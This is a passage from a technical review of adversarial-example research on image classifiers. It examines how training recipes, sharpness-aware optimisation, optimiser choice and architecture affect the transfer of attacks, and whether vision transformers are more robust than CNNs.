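Gubri and colleagues tested the first part of this account by estimating how far each SGD step overshot the lowest point along its direction. Steps overshot more in the five epochs before each drop than in the epochs just after it.

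### Do networks learn robust features first?

An earlier explanation for the benefit of stopping early distinguishes between robust and non-robust features. Both help predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse the non-robust ones. According to this explanation, networks learn mostly robust features at first and add non-robust ones later, so a surrogate stopped early would rely on more general patterns, which other networks share.

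Gubri and colleagues tested this with modified versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier work, some containing mainly robust features and others mainly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, a surrogate trained on the robust version should get steadily worse during training, and one trained on the non-robust version should improve. Instead, both followed the usual curve, peaking after the learning-rate drops and then declining.

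They also reversed the test, training the surrogate on ordinary CIFAR-10 and attacking targets trained on the modified versions. The same stage of the surrogate's training worked best against every target, including three trained on non-robust features.

These results are strong evidence against the explanation that networks simply switch from robust to non-robust features. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured transfer and not which features the networks used. The link with sharpness is so far only a correlation, since lowering the learning rate changes many properties of the network at once.

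### Seeking flat regions directly

Gubri and colleagues ran a more direct test by making the surrogate flatter without stopping training early. They used SAM, an optimiser that seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, and several of its variants. They also tried stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from the last quarter of training.

SAM produced better surrogates when the size of its neighbourhood, ρ, was 0.3 to 0.4 rather than the usual 0.05. The table gives average success rates against ten targets at 4/255 with ResNet-50 surrogates, and training compute relative to a full SGD run.

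| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, full training | 56.1% | 17.8% | 1 | 1 |
| SGD, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| SWA | 60.3% | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Mild adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% | 8 | 4 |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 85.5% | 48.8% | 2 | 2 |

Stopping early raised success by 14 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on ImageNet. SAM with a large neighbourhood did far better on both datasets, and it needed no early stopping.

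In the first version of their paper, Gubri and colleagues report that SAM improved on early stopping by up to 47 percentage points. The largest gap for a single target in its main tables is 45.6 points, on a ResNeXt-50, where the success rate rose from 27.7% to 73.3%. The later version gives a maximum of 28.8 points, which is the average gain over the ten ImageNet targets.

Better clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement, because an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained with the large neighbourhood had lower clean accuracy (67.9%) than one trained with SGD (69.8%) or with SAM and the usual neighbourhood (70.3%).

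Not every form of regularisation helps. Stronger weight decay made the surrogate worse, and the best coefficient was the one used to train the targets. All the targets used the same weight decay, so this result might partly reflect the benefit of sharing a recipe with the target.

The choice of checkpoint can also distort a comparison of surrogates. If two recipes differ in augmentation, but one also uses a step schedule and the other a cosine schedule, a researcher who compares their last checkpoints may mistake the effect of the schedule for that of the augmentation.

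### SGD against adaptive optimisers

The classic ResNet recipe uses SGD, while the newer recipes use AdamW or LAMB, which adapt the step size for each weight. There is a theoretical reason to expect networks trained with SGD to be harder to fool.

Take a linear model with more weights than training images, and train it to give a score of exactly 1 or −1 for each image. Many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent with a squared loss, starting from zero, finds the set with the smallest length $\|w\|_2$. The distance from a training image to the decision boundary is then

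$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}$$

so the smallest weights also give the greatest distance under the L2 norm. An adaptive optimiser enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, which can lead to a different solution that relies more on minor features. The attacker can then gain by changing those features too.

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that, on one constructed problem, SGD finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods do under both the L2 and L∞ norms. But the problem was designed in earlier work to make adaptive methods generalise badly, so the result doesn't establish that SGD is usually more robust.

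*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that, in networks used in practice, the choice between SGD and adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp makes relatively little difference to clean accuracy but a larger difference to robustness. A change of optimiser can therefore distort a comparison of vulnerability even when clean accuracy is similar.

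The comparison is harder for transformers, because DeiT's ViT-B lost so much clean accuracy under SGD that any difference in robustness could reflect worse training. Each optimiser would need its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, and Zimmer and Karame's experiments suggest that these settings can also change the result.

### Does SAM make the model itself harder to fool?

Training a network with SAM clearly makes it more useful to an attacker as a surrogate, but may also help it resist attacks on itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) reports higher robustness than with standard training and no loss of clean accuracy. It suggests SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less compute in some situations.

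*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) notably improves adversarial robustness compared with standard optimisers such as Adam. In its theoretical model, both SAM and adversarial training make the classifier give more weight to robust features.

Because weights and pixels are linked, training against changes in the weights should also protect against some changes in the pixels, which is another reason to expect some benefit from SAM. However, SAM normally computes one weight change for a whole batch of images, while an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Wei and colleagues also note that SAM and adversarial training use perturbations of different strengths, which leads to different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

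SAM trains only on clean images, so it is unlikely to protect a model much against strong attacks at a budget of 8/255. A convincing test would use a smaller budget and AutoAttack, since a smoother loss can also change how well any single attack works.

If SAM affects target networks the way the smoother settings did in Zimmer and Karame's experiments, a network trained with it would do slightly better than an SGD-trained network against white-box attacks but worse against transfer attacks.

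## How large is the effect of the recipe compared with that of the architecture?

Most of the experiments so far changed the recipe and kept the architecture fixed. Hwang and colleagues measured both effects on the same scale. When two ResNet-50s differed only in their random seeds, adversarial examples made on one model also fooled the other on about 69% of images. The rate was about 26% when their recipes differed, and about 15% between models with different architectures.

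Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the recipe. The order of the three figures supports this, but their models that differed in architecture also differed in recipe, so the effect of architecture alone is unknown.

The scores show how far two models share adversarial examples, not which of them is harder to fool.

### How SAT works

For a pair of models A and B, let $X_{AB}$ be the images that both label correctly. PGD makes one adversarial example from each image x using A's gradients ($x_A$) and another using B's ($x_B$). SAT is then

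$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right]$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the model mislabels the other model's example, and 0 otherwise. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If B's examples fool A on 30% of the shared images and A's examples fool B on 20%, the mutual fooling rate is 25% and SAT is log 25, or 3.22. The highest possible value is log 100, or about 4.61.

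Hwang and colleagues took 69 ImageNet models from the timm library, all with clean accuracy between 79% and 83%. They left out models trained on extra data or by distillation, and those with unusually small or large input sizes. They attacked the models with 50-step PGD at 8/255 on 5,000 validation images.

Sampling noise is small. Across ten samples of 5,000 images each, the fooling rate between a ConvNeXt-T (a recent CNN) and a Swin-T (a transformer) had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points.

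The choice of attack also made little difference to how pairs ranked. On eight of the models, SAT scores from PGD and from AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. But all eight had different architectures, so this check doesn't cover models that differ only in their recipes. The choice of attack may matter more for those models, as it did when Zhang and colleagues measured how label smoothing affects transfer.

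### Seeds, hyperparameters and recipes

To measure the effect of training, the researchers assembled three sets of models for each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-S (a small ViT).

The seed sets contain networks trained from scratch with the same settings but different random starting weights. In the hyperparameter sets, each network has its own randomly chosen numerical settings. For ResNet-50, the learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 and weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.0005, with a step or cosine schedule. The ranges for ViT-S were much narrower, 0.0001 to 0.0005 for the learning rate and 0.01 to 0.05 for weight decay, because training became unstable at higher values.

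The recipe sets mostly consist of published models. The 22 ResNet-50s are:

- one with PyTorch's standard training
- four from GluonCV, another image library
- two that learned partly from about a billion additional images, one semi-supervised and one semi-weakly supervised
- five with Cutout, Mixup, CutMix, or versions of Mixup and CutMix that mix internal features
- ten from the work of Wightman and colleagues on improved ResNet recipes.

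The seven ViT-S models use the original ViT recipe, DeiT, DeiT with distillation, DeiT III, MoCo v3, MAE and BYOL.

The table gives the average SAT over all pairs in each set. The last column converts it back to a mutual fooling rate by taking the exponential.

| Models compared | Number of models | Average SAT | Mutual fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, different seeds | 21 | 4.23 | 69% |
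| ResNet-50, different hyperparameters | 28 | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, different recipes | 22 | 3.27 | 26% |
| ViT-S, different seeds | 16 | 4.21 | 67% |
| ViT-S, different hyperparameters | 9 | 4.22 | 68% |
| ViT-S, different recipes | 7 | 3.44 | 31% |
| Different architectures | 69 | 2.73 | 15% |

Because SAT is a logarithm, averaging it gives the geometric mean of the fooling rates, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the rates differ. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have an ordinary mean of 25% but a geometric mean of 15%. The ordinary mean across the 69 architectures is therefore probably above 15%, and pairs with very little transfer strongly influence every row.

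### Is 15% the effect of architecture?

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the 69 models also differ in seeds, hyperparameters and, partly, recipes. They argue that this is unavoidable because each architecture needs suitable training to reach high accuracy. The 15% therefore reflects differences in architecture and, to some extent, in recipe.

The 69 architectures were not all trained with the same recipe. For example, DeiT-S and ViT-S with 16-pixel patches count as two of the 69, but the same two sets of weights appear in the recipe set as two versions of one architecture. This affects only one of the 2,346 pairs. The ResNet-50 among the 69 also can't have been trained with the classic recipe, since that gives about 76% accuracy and the minimum for the set was 79%.

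The test procedure may also exaggerate the effect of architecture. About 20 of the 69 models take images larger than 224 pixels. When two models had different input sizes, the researchers resized the attacked image to fit the target model. Resizing can blur a fine perturbation, which would lower transfer for reasons mostly unrelated to how the two networks work.

Other choices exaggerate the effect of the recipe. The recipe sets include extra data, distillation and self-supervised pretraining, but the set of 69 leaves out extra data and distillation, so the recipe sets probably contain a wider range of training methods.

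The ResNet-50 recipe set also contains some differences in architecture, which may make the recipe effect look larger than it is. Its four GluonCV models are versions v1b, v1c, v1d and v1s. In the list of 69, the v1c version of ResNet-101 counts as a separate architecture because it begins with three small convolutions instead of one large one, so at least one "recipe" in the ResNet-50 set is also a change of architecture.

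### Which parts of the architecture?

To find out which design choices matter, the researchers described each of the 69 models by 13 features, such as its normalisation layers, activation function and stem (the first layers, which process the raw pixels). They fitted a regression model to predict a pair's SAT from the features on which the two models differ. They then shuffled one feature at a time to measure how much the predictions relied on it.

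The basic type of network, such as CNN or transformer, mattered most. The stem and the input resolution mattered about as much as the normalisation and activation layers, while efficient types of convolution mattered little.

None of the 13 features describes the recipe. If transformers are usually trained with one kind of recipe and CNNs with another, the recipe's effect appears in the regression as an effect of network type. Input resolution is also partly a training choice, since published recipes use both 160-pixel and 224-pixel training images.

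The same problem affects the clusters that Hwang and colleagues formed from the SAT scores. One cluster contains ViTs and DeiTs, but also ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, two networks built from fully connected layers. All of them cut the image into 16-pixel patches, and either this or similar training may explain why they cluster together.

Two further tests give better evidence that architecture matters. The researchers checked which clusters best fitted a distilled DeiT-S and a GluonCV version of ResNeXt-50 (a variant of ResNet), neither of which was in the original set. Each fell into the cluster of the model with the same architecture, despite their different training. This evidence is useful, but it covers only two models, and the test used a quicker one-way version of SAT.

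The researchers also built ensembles by averaging the models' logits, and measured their accuracy on clean images. Ensembles of ResNet-50s or ViT-S models trained with different recipes did better than ensembles whose members differed only in seed or hyperparameters. Mixing architectures helped more, but again the models with different architectures also differed somewhat in recipe.

### Comparing the two drops

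The seed sets provide a baseline, since even two networks trained in the same way don't share all their adversarial examples. For ResNet-50, changing the recipe lowers the average SAT by 4.23 − 3.27 = 0.96. Moving from the seed set to the 69 architectures lowers it by 4.23 − 2.73 = 1.50. The ratio is

$$\frac{4.23-3.27}{4.23-2.73}=\frac{0.96}{1.50}=0.64$$

and for ViT-S it is

$$\frac{4.21-3.44}{4.21-2.73}=\frac{0.77}{1.48}=0.52$$

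The drop from seeds to recipes is therefore between about half and two thirds of the drop from seeds to architectures. The ratio is higher when the drops are measured in percentage points. The fooling rate falls by 42 points for ResNet-50 recipes and 53 points for architectures, a ratio of about 0.8. For ViT-S, the ratio is about 0.7.

These averages do not show that the recipe explains half to two thirds of the variance and architecture the rest. Estimating those shares would require training every architecture with every recipe, then splitting the variation in results into parts due to architecture, recipe and particular combinations of the two. Here the averages come from separate sets of models, and the drop credited to architecture already includes some of the recipe's effect. Unlike a true share of variance, the recipe's estimated share also depends on which set of models serves as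 the baseline.

If we assume that the effects of recipe and architecture add up on the logarithmic scale, we can roughly estimate how much this overlap could matter. If the 69 models had all used the same recipe, architecture would account for the full drop of 1.50. If their recipes had varied as much as those of the 22 ResNet-50s, the recipe would account for 0.96 of the drop and architecture for only 0.54. If they had varied as much as those of the ViT-S models, the figures would be 0.77 and 0.71.

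The truth probably lies between these extremes, and the second is less likely because Hwang and colleagues excluded unusual training methods. The data show that the recipe's effect is too large to ignore, but they don't establish whether it is larger than the architecture's, because the range includes values at which the recipe matters more.

### What the averages hide

The 26% and 31% do not measure the effect of any single recipe change, and the sets provide no separate estimates for augmentation, labels, supervision or data. Some pairs in the ResNet-50 average differ in one ingredient, such as Mixup and CutMix, while others differ in almost everything, such as the classic recipe and A1. In 45 of the pairs, both models come from the same study by Wightman and colleagues.

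The two ResNet-50s trained with additional images also complicate the comparison. They appear in 41 of the 231 pairs, and any unusual behaviour in those pairs could come from the extra images rather than from the training method.

With only seven ViT-S models, one recipe can have a large effect on the average, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. For example, if the six pairs with MAE had a fooling rate of 10%, the other 15 would have to average about 39% for the overall rate to be 31%. MAE could plausibly be such a recipe, because it was unusually easy to fool in other tests, but the published averages aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

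Accuracy may also play a part. Hwang and colleagues limited the 69 models to a narrow range of accuracy to control for this, but a ResNet-50 trained with PyTorch's standard recipe falls below that range. Errors on clean images don't count towards SAT, but a less accurate model could still be less confident on the images it gets right, and so easier to fool.

Training length seems to have a smaller effect than these differences, at least within a single run. On CIFAR-10, a network after 20 of its 180 epochs had a SAT of 4.46 with its final version, which corresponds to a mutual fooling rate of about 86%. The two versions share their starting weights and the first 20 epochs of training, so separate runs of different lengths might differ more.

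The researchers also compared five ResNet-18s adversarially trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. Their average SAT was 3.15, or about 23%, close to that of the ResNet-50 recipe set. The similar scores don't show that the five networks differed from one another as much as ordinary models with different recipes do, because SAT assumes that an attack almost always fools the model on which it was made, and adversarial training is meant to prevent that. A low score can therefore mean that both models resist the attack, even if they share the same weaknesses.

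### Why tuning mattered so much more in another study

Changing the hyperparameters barely altered SAT for ViT-S and lowered the ResNet-50 fooling rate only from 69% to 57%. But Zimmer and Karame reported that a low learning rate can make a network much harder to fool with transferred examples. Differences in the settings, the measure and the averaging can explain most of the disagreement between these results.

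The most important difference between the studies is the range of learning rates they tested. Hwang and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01 for ResNet-50. Zimmer and Karame also found that varying the rate between 0.01 and 0.4 had almost no effect on a single CIFAR-10 network under the transfer attack, and only a small effect on ImageNet. The large gains on CIFAR-10 came at rates well below 0.01.

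The two ranges overlap more for weight decay. Zimmer and Karame's network kept 18% accuracy at a coefficient of 0.00001, the lowest value that Hwang and colleagues used, and about 1% at 0.0001. Differences in weight decay might account for some of the drop in the ResNet-50 hyperparameter set, though Zimmer and Karame tested weight decay only on CIFAR-10.

The studies also measured different things. Zimmer and Karame tested only how well a target model resists attack, while SAT averages the rates at which two models' adversarial examples fool each other. Suppose a low learning rate halved the rate at which a model is fooled, from 70% to 35%, but adversarial examples made on that model still fooled other models 70% of the time. A one-way test would show a fall of 35 points, while the two-way average would fall by 17.5 points, to 52.5%.

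Averaging over a whole set of models can hide even more. With each model's learning rate chosen at random from six values, about 31% of pairs would contain at least one model trained at the lowest rate. If the mutual fooling rate were half as high in those pairs and unchanged in the rest, the average SAT would fall by 0.21, from 4.23 to 4.02. The actual average was 4.05. One extreme setting could therefore have a substantial effect and change the average only slightly, though these figures don't show that this happened.

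In tests by Andreina and colleagues, mixing architectures within an ensemble had little effect. This does not necessarily contradict what Hwang and colleagues found about architecture, because two models in an ensemble can share few adversarial examples with each other and still both be vulnerable to examples made on a varied group of outside surrogates.

### Later transfer studies

Later transfer studies have mostly varied the attack or the architecture. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, uses the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate by default. In that benchmark, the RAP attack, which searches for perturbations that still work when further noise opposes them, succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG-16, 53.7% against Swin and 23.8% against ViT. Because the benchmark has only one set of weights for each target architecture, it can't show how much of the difference between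 targets comes from the recipe.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared PyTorch's pretrained CNNs by their internal activations instead of their adversarial examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.45 and ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. For some attacks, they predicted the transfer success rate with more than 90% accuracy, but results varied across subsets of the data. They attribute the similarities mainly to architecture. However, their comparison did not include several differently trained versions of the same network, so it cannot show how similar two networks of one architecture would be with different training.

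*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) has a more informative design, testing each architecture with both standard and adversarial training. It pairs four small surrogate architectures with eight larger target architectures, which gives 32 pairs for each combination of training types. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The budget was 16/255, and the table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images.

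| Surrogate's training | Target with standard training | Target with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial | 26.58% | 13.16% |

With the architectures held fixed, changing how the surrogate was trained lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points, but lowered that of standard targets by only 6 points. The effect of the surrogate's recipe therefore depends strongly on the target's recipe.

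The results also allow a rough comparison with the effect of architecture. When both models had adversarial training, target accuracy averaged 9.02% for the 21 pairs of CNNs and 11.95% for the one pair of ViTs. The overall average of 13.16% implies an average of about 22% for the ten pairs that combine a CNN with a ViT. Pairing a CNN with a ViT thus raised the target's accuracy by about 13 points compared with pairs of CNNs, much less than the 35 points from changing the surrogate's training.

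This reverses the order Hwang and colleagues found, but the change of recipe was much more drastic than adding Mixup or lengthening the schedule. The surrogate architectures also included only one ViT, as did the targets. The standard models used ready-made TensorFlow weights, while Awad and colleagues did the adversarial training themselves, so the two groups may differ in other training settings as well. Awad and colleagues also counted images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, which makes the table's columns harder to compare than its rows.

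## Are vision transformers more robust than CNNs once the recipe is matched?

In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers are harder to fool than CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the models in these comparisons also differed in size, training data and recipe. They compared two networks of similar size and were able to remove the transformer's advantage under attack, but its advantage on unusual images remained. However, one of the changes that closed the gap under attack was to the architecture, not the recipe.

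### The claims of 2021

The usual argument for transformers is that attention combines information from the whole image. A CNN builds its answer from small neighbourhoods, so a local perturbation should damage it more. *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports that the early studies consistently took this view. One of them, by Rulin Shao and others (not the distillation study discussed earlier), added that transformers' features contain less low-level detail and that adding convolutional blocks to transformers makes them easier to fool.

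In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked public models with 20-step PGD. The table gives the share of images each model got wrong and the average L2 length of the perturbations DeepFool needed. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Model | Training data | Clean | PGD, 0.1/255 | PGD, 0.3/255 | PGD, 1/255 | DeepFool length |
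|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 9.3% | 22.6% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 0.425 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 14.4% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 0.308 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 20.8% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 0.261 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 7.0% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 99.5% | 0.287 |
| ResNet-50 | about a billion images with hashtags, then ImageNet | 3.7% | 39.4% | 90.2% | 98.4% | 0.149 |

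At 0.3/255 the transformers did clearly better. Benz and colleagues note that the ranking can reverse at 0.1/255, but their counting rule probably explains this. They count every wrong label as a success for the attack, even when the model had already mislabeled the clean image. At 0.1/255 the ViT-L/16 got more images wrong than the ordinary ResNet-50, but the attack added only 24 points to its error, compared with 29 for the ResNet-50.

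Training can make a large difference. DeepFool needed a perturbation only half as large to fool the ResNet-50 trained with extra data as to fool the one trained on ImageNet alone, while the latter differed little from the ViT-B/16 (0.287 and 0.308). Under PGD at 0.3/255 the pattern reversed, with a gap of 18 points between those two architectures and 4 between the two ResNet-50s. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than the architecture.

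They nevertheless suggest that one architectural difference may make CNNs easier to attack. A CNN recognises a pattern wherever it appears, so an attacker can repeat a misleading pattern across the whole image. To illustrate this, they trained small networks on two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The C&W attack needed a perturbation of length 12.6 to fool the CNN and 27.8 to fool the transformer. With only one image per class, the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it, and they call the link between this property and robustness vague.

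Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that transformers had no advantage under white-box attacks. With ImageNet perturbations of up to about 16/255, C&W and Auto-PGD reduced every model to 0% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the results of Benz and colleagues, whose models were also nearly all fooled by perturbations of 1/255.

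The ranking changed again under single-step attacks. Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracy under FGSM on ImageNet and found 60.9% for a large BiT model (a ResNet variant with large-scale pretraining), 27.9% for a ViT-L/16 and 18.1% for a ResNet-152. Xu and colleagues summarise a separate study by Bhojanapalli and others, in which ResNets did better than transformers of the same size under FGSM but worse under PGD.

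Mahmood and colleagues' main positive finding is about transfer, or how often adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. For each pair of models, they used images that both classified correctly and reported the most successful of three attacks. On ImageNet, examples made for a BiT version of ResNet-50 fooled a ViT-L/16 11.8% of the time, and examples made for the ViT-L/16 fooled the BiT model 34.3% of the time.

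Adversarial examples also generally transferred poorly between BiT models and ordinary ResNets. Both are CNNs, so attention can't be the reason, but the difference in pretraining is a plausible explanation. The ViTs and BiT models both had large-scale pretraining and still shared few adversarial examples, which suggests that architecture matters too. The SAT results also suggest that both matter, since changing either the recipe or the architecture lowered transfer.

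### What differed between the models

A typical comparison from this period tested a public ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters, against a public ResNet-50, with about 25 million. Many ViTs were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K or a larger dataset, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The two networks usually also differed in augmentation, optimiser, schedule and training length, as the DeiT and classic ResNet-50 recipes do.

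Earlier sections showed that training choices can make a network easier or harder to fool, so nobody could predict whether the transformer's recipe was making it more or less robust.

### How Bai and colleagues matched the networks

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of nearly the same size. They cut DeiT's usual training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation because they feared these would regularise the shorter run too strongly.

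| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 22 million |
| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Schedule | step | cosine |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix |
| Clean accuracy | 76.9% | 76.8% |

At this starting point, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 match in size, data, length of training and clean accuracy, but not in optimiser, schedule or augmentation. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness level), DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0.0%.

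The 4-point gap is much smaller than the 18 points that Benz and colleagues found at a similar budget between a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. The two studies used different attacks and test images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller gap suggests that differences in size and training had inflated the transformer's lead.

Bai and colleagues then ran two other tests, one on adversarially trained networks and one with adversarial patches, because a budget of 4/255 defeats any network with standard training. They did not repeat the same attack on a ResNet-50 trained with the rest of the transformer's recipe, which would have been the next step.

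### Patch attacks and the role of CutMix

The Texture Patch Attack covers small parts of the image with textured patches and optimises their pattern. By default, it uses four patches and changes at most 10% of the image. It can change each pixel in that area by any amount, so it has no budget ε in the usual sense.

ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, a far larger gap than under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation caused the gap, since CutMix already trains the network on images containing a rectangle from another image. They retrained the ResNet-50 with every combination of DeiT-S's three augmentations.

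| Augmentation of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

When trained with the same three augmentations as DeiT-S, the ResNet-50 reached almost the same accuracy under attack. With CutMix alone, it was more accurate than DeiT-S. When the attack used ten patches, the best ResNet-50 had 34.5% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for DeiT-S.

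This is the clearest case in the dispute of a recipe producing a difference that looked architectural, but it is specific to patch attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, Mixup and CutMix offered little or no protection against multi-step attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. CutMix probably helped against patches because it resembles a patch attack. Adding Mixup to CutMix lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the gains from the two augmentations are not additive.

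### The activation function

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S on adversarial examples, and found ResNet-50 less robust to perturbation attacks at 4/255. Using the transformer's optimiser, AdamW, made ResNet-50's training collapse, and using the transformer's strong augmentations made it unstable. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, however, made it more robust.

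An activation function is the simple non-linear step that follows many of a network's layers. ResNets use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers normally use GELU, which is smooth:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
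|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The CNN matches DeiT-S almost exactly. Bai and colleagues conclude that CNNs can be as robust as transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". But an activation function remains part of the network after training, and Hwang and colleagues counted it among their 13 architectural features. The result therefore shows that a CNN can match DeiT-S without attention, but not that the training recipe caused the original gap.

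### The gap on shifted data

Bai and colleagues also tested the models on images that differ from the training data but were not altered by an attacker. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that classifiers find hard, ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions such as blur and noise, and Stylized-ImageNet removes an object's texture but keeps its shape. The table gives accuracy for every dataset except ImageNet-C, for which it gives a measure of error, so lower is better.

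| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classic recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, distilled from DeiT-S | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 8.8% | 50.3 | 9.5% |
| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

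The best 100-epoch recipe that Bai and colleagues found combined SGD, a cosine schedule, RandAugment and Mixup. The transformer stayed ahead on all three datasets, so they credited its attention-based architecture and called the effect of the recipe subtle. Their figures suggest a larger effect, since the recipe closed about a third of the original gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two datasets.

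The size of the remaining gap also depends on whether the models are similarly accurate on clean images. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S led the ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it was also more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues therefore compared it with a ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy but about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S. The lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points, though it was still 3 points on both of the other measures.

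### Which part of the transformer helps?

A year later, two of the researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, argued against their earlier explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They and their colleagues trained DeiT-S and a range of CNNs with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. Like the earlier paper, they attribute the ResNet-50's weakness on shifted data under this recipe to its architecture, but they disagree that the cause is its lack of attention.

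A transformer differs from a ResNet in many details besides attention, and Wang and colleagues copied three of them into four modified ResNet designs. They made the first layer cut the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 or 11 by 11, and kept one normalisation layer and one activation in each block instead of three of each. They adjusted the depth to keep the amount of computation close to that of DeiT-S.

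| Network | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Four redesigned CNNs | 79.0% to 79.9% | 18.6% to 20.2% | 40.9 to 42.3 | 45.9% to 48.7% | 32.8% to 35.2% |

All four redesigned CNNs beat DeiT-S on every shifted dataset, including ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions of objects) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). In one design, the patch layer alone raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Transformers and CNNs are therefore each a combination of design choices, and comparing the two can't show which choice matters, even when the training recipe is fixed.

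### Each network with its own recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to the matched recipe because cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularisation made it considerably less accurate. DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy in the matched comparison and 79.9% in the longer run. They consider results for a weakened transformer of limited use to someone who wants the most robust model available.

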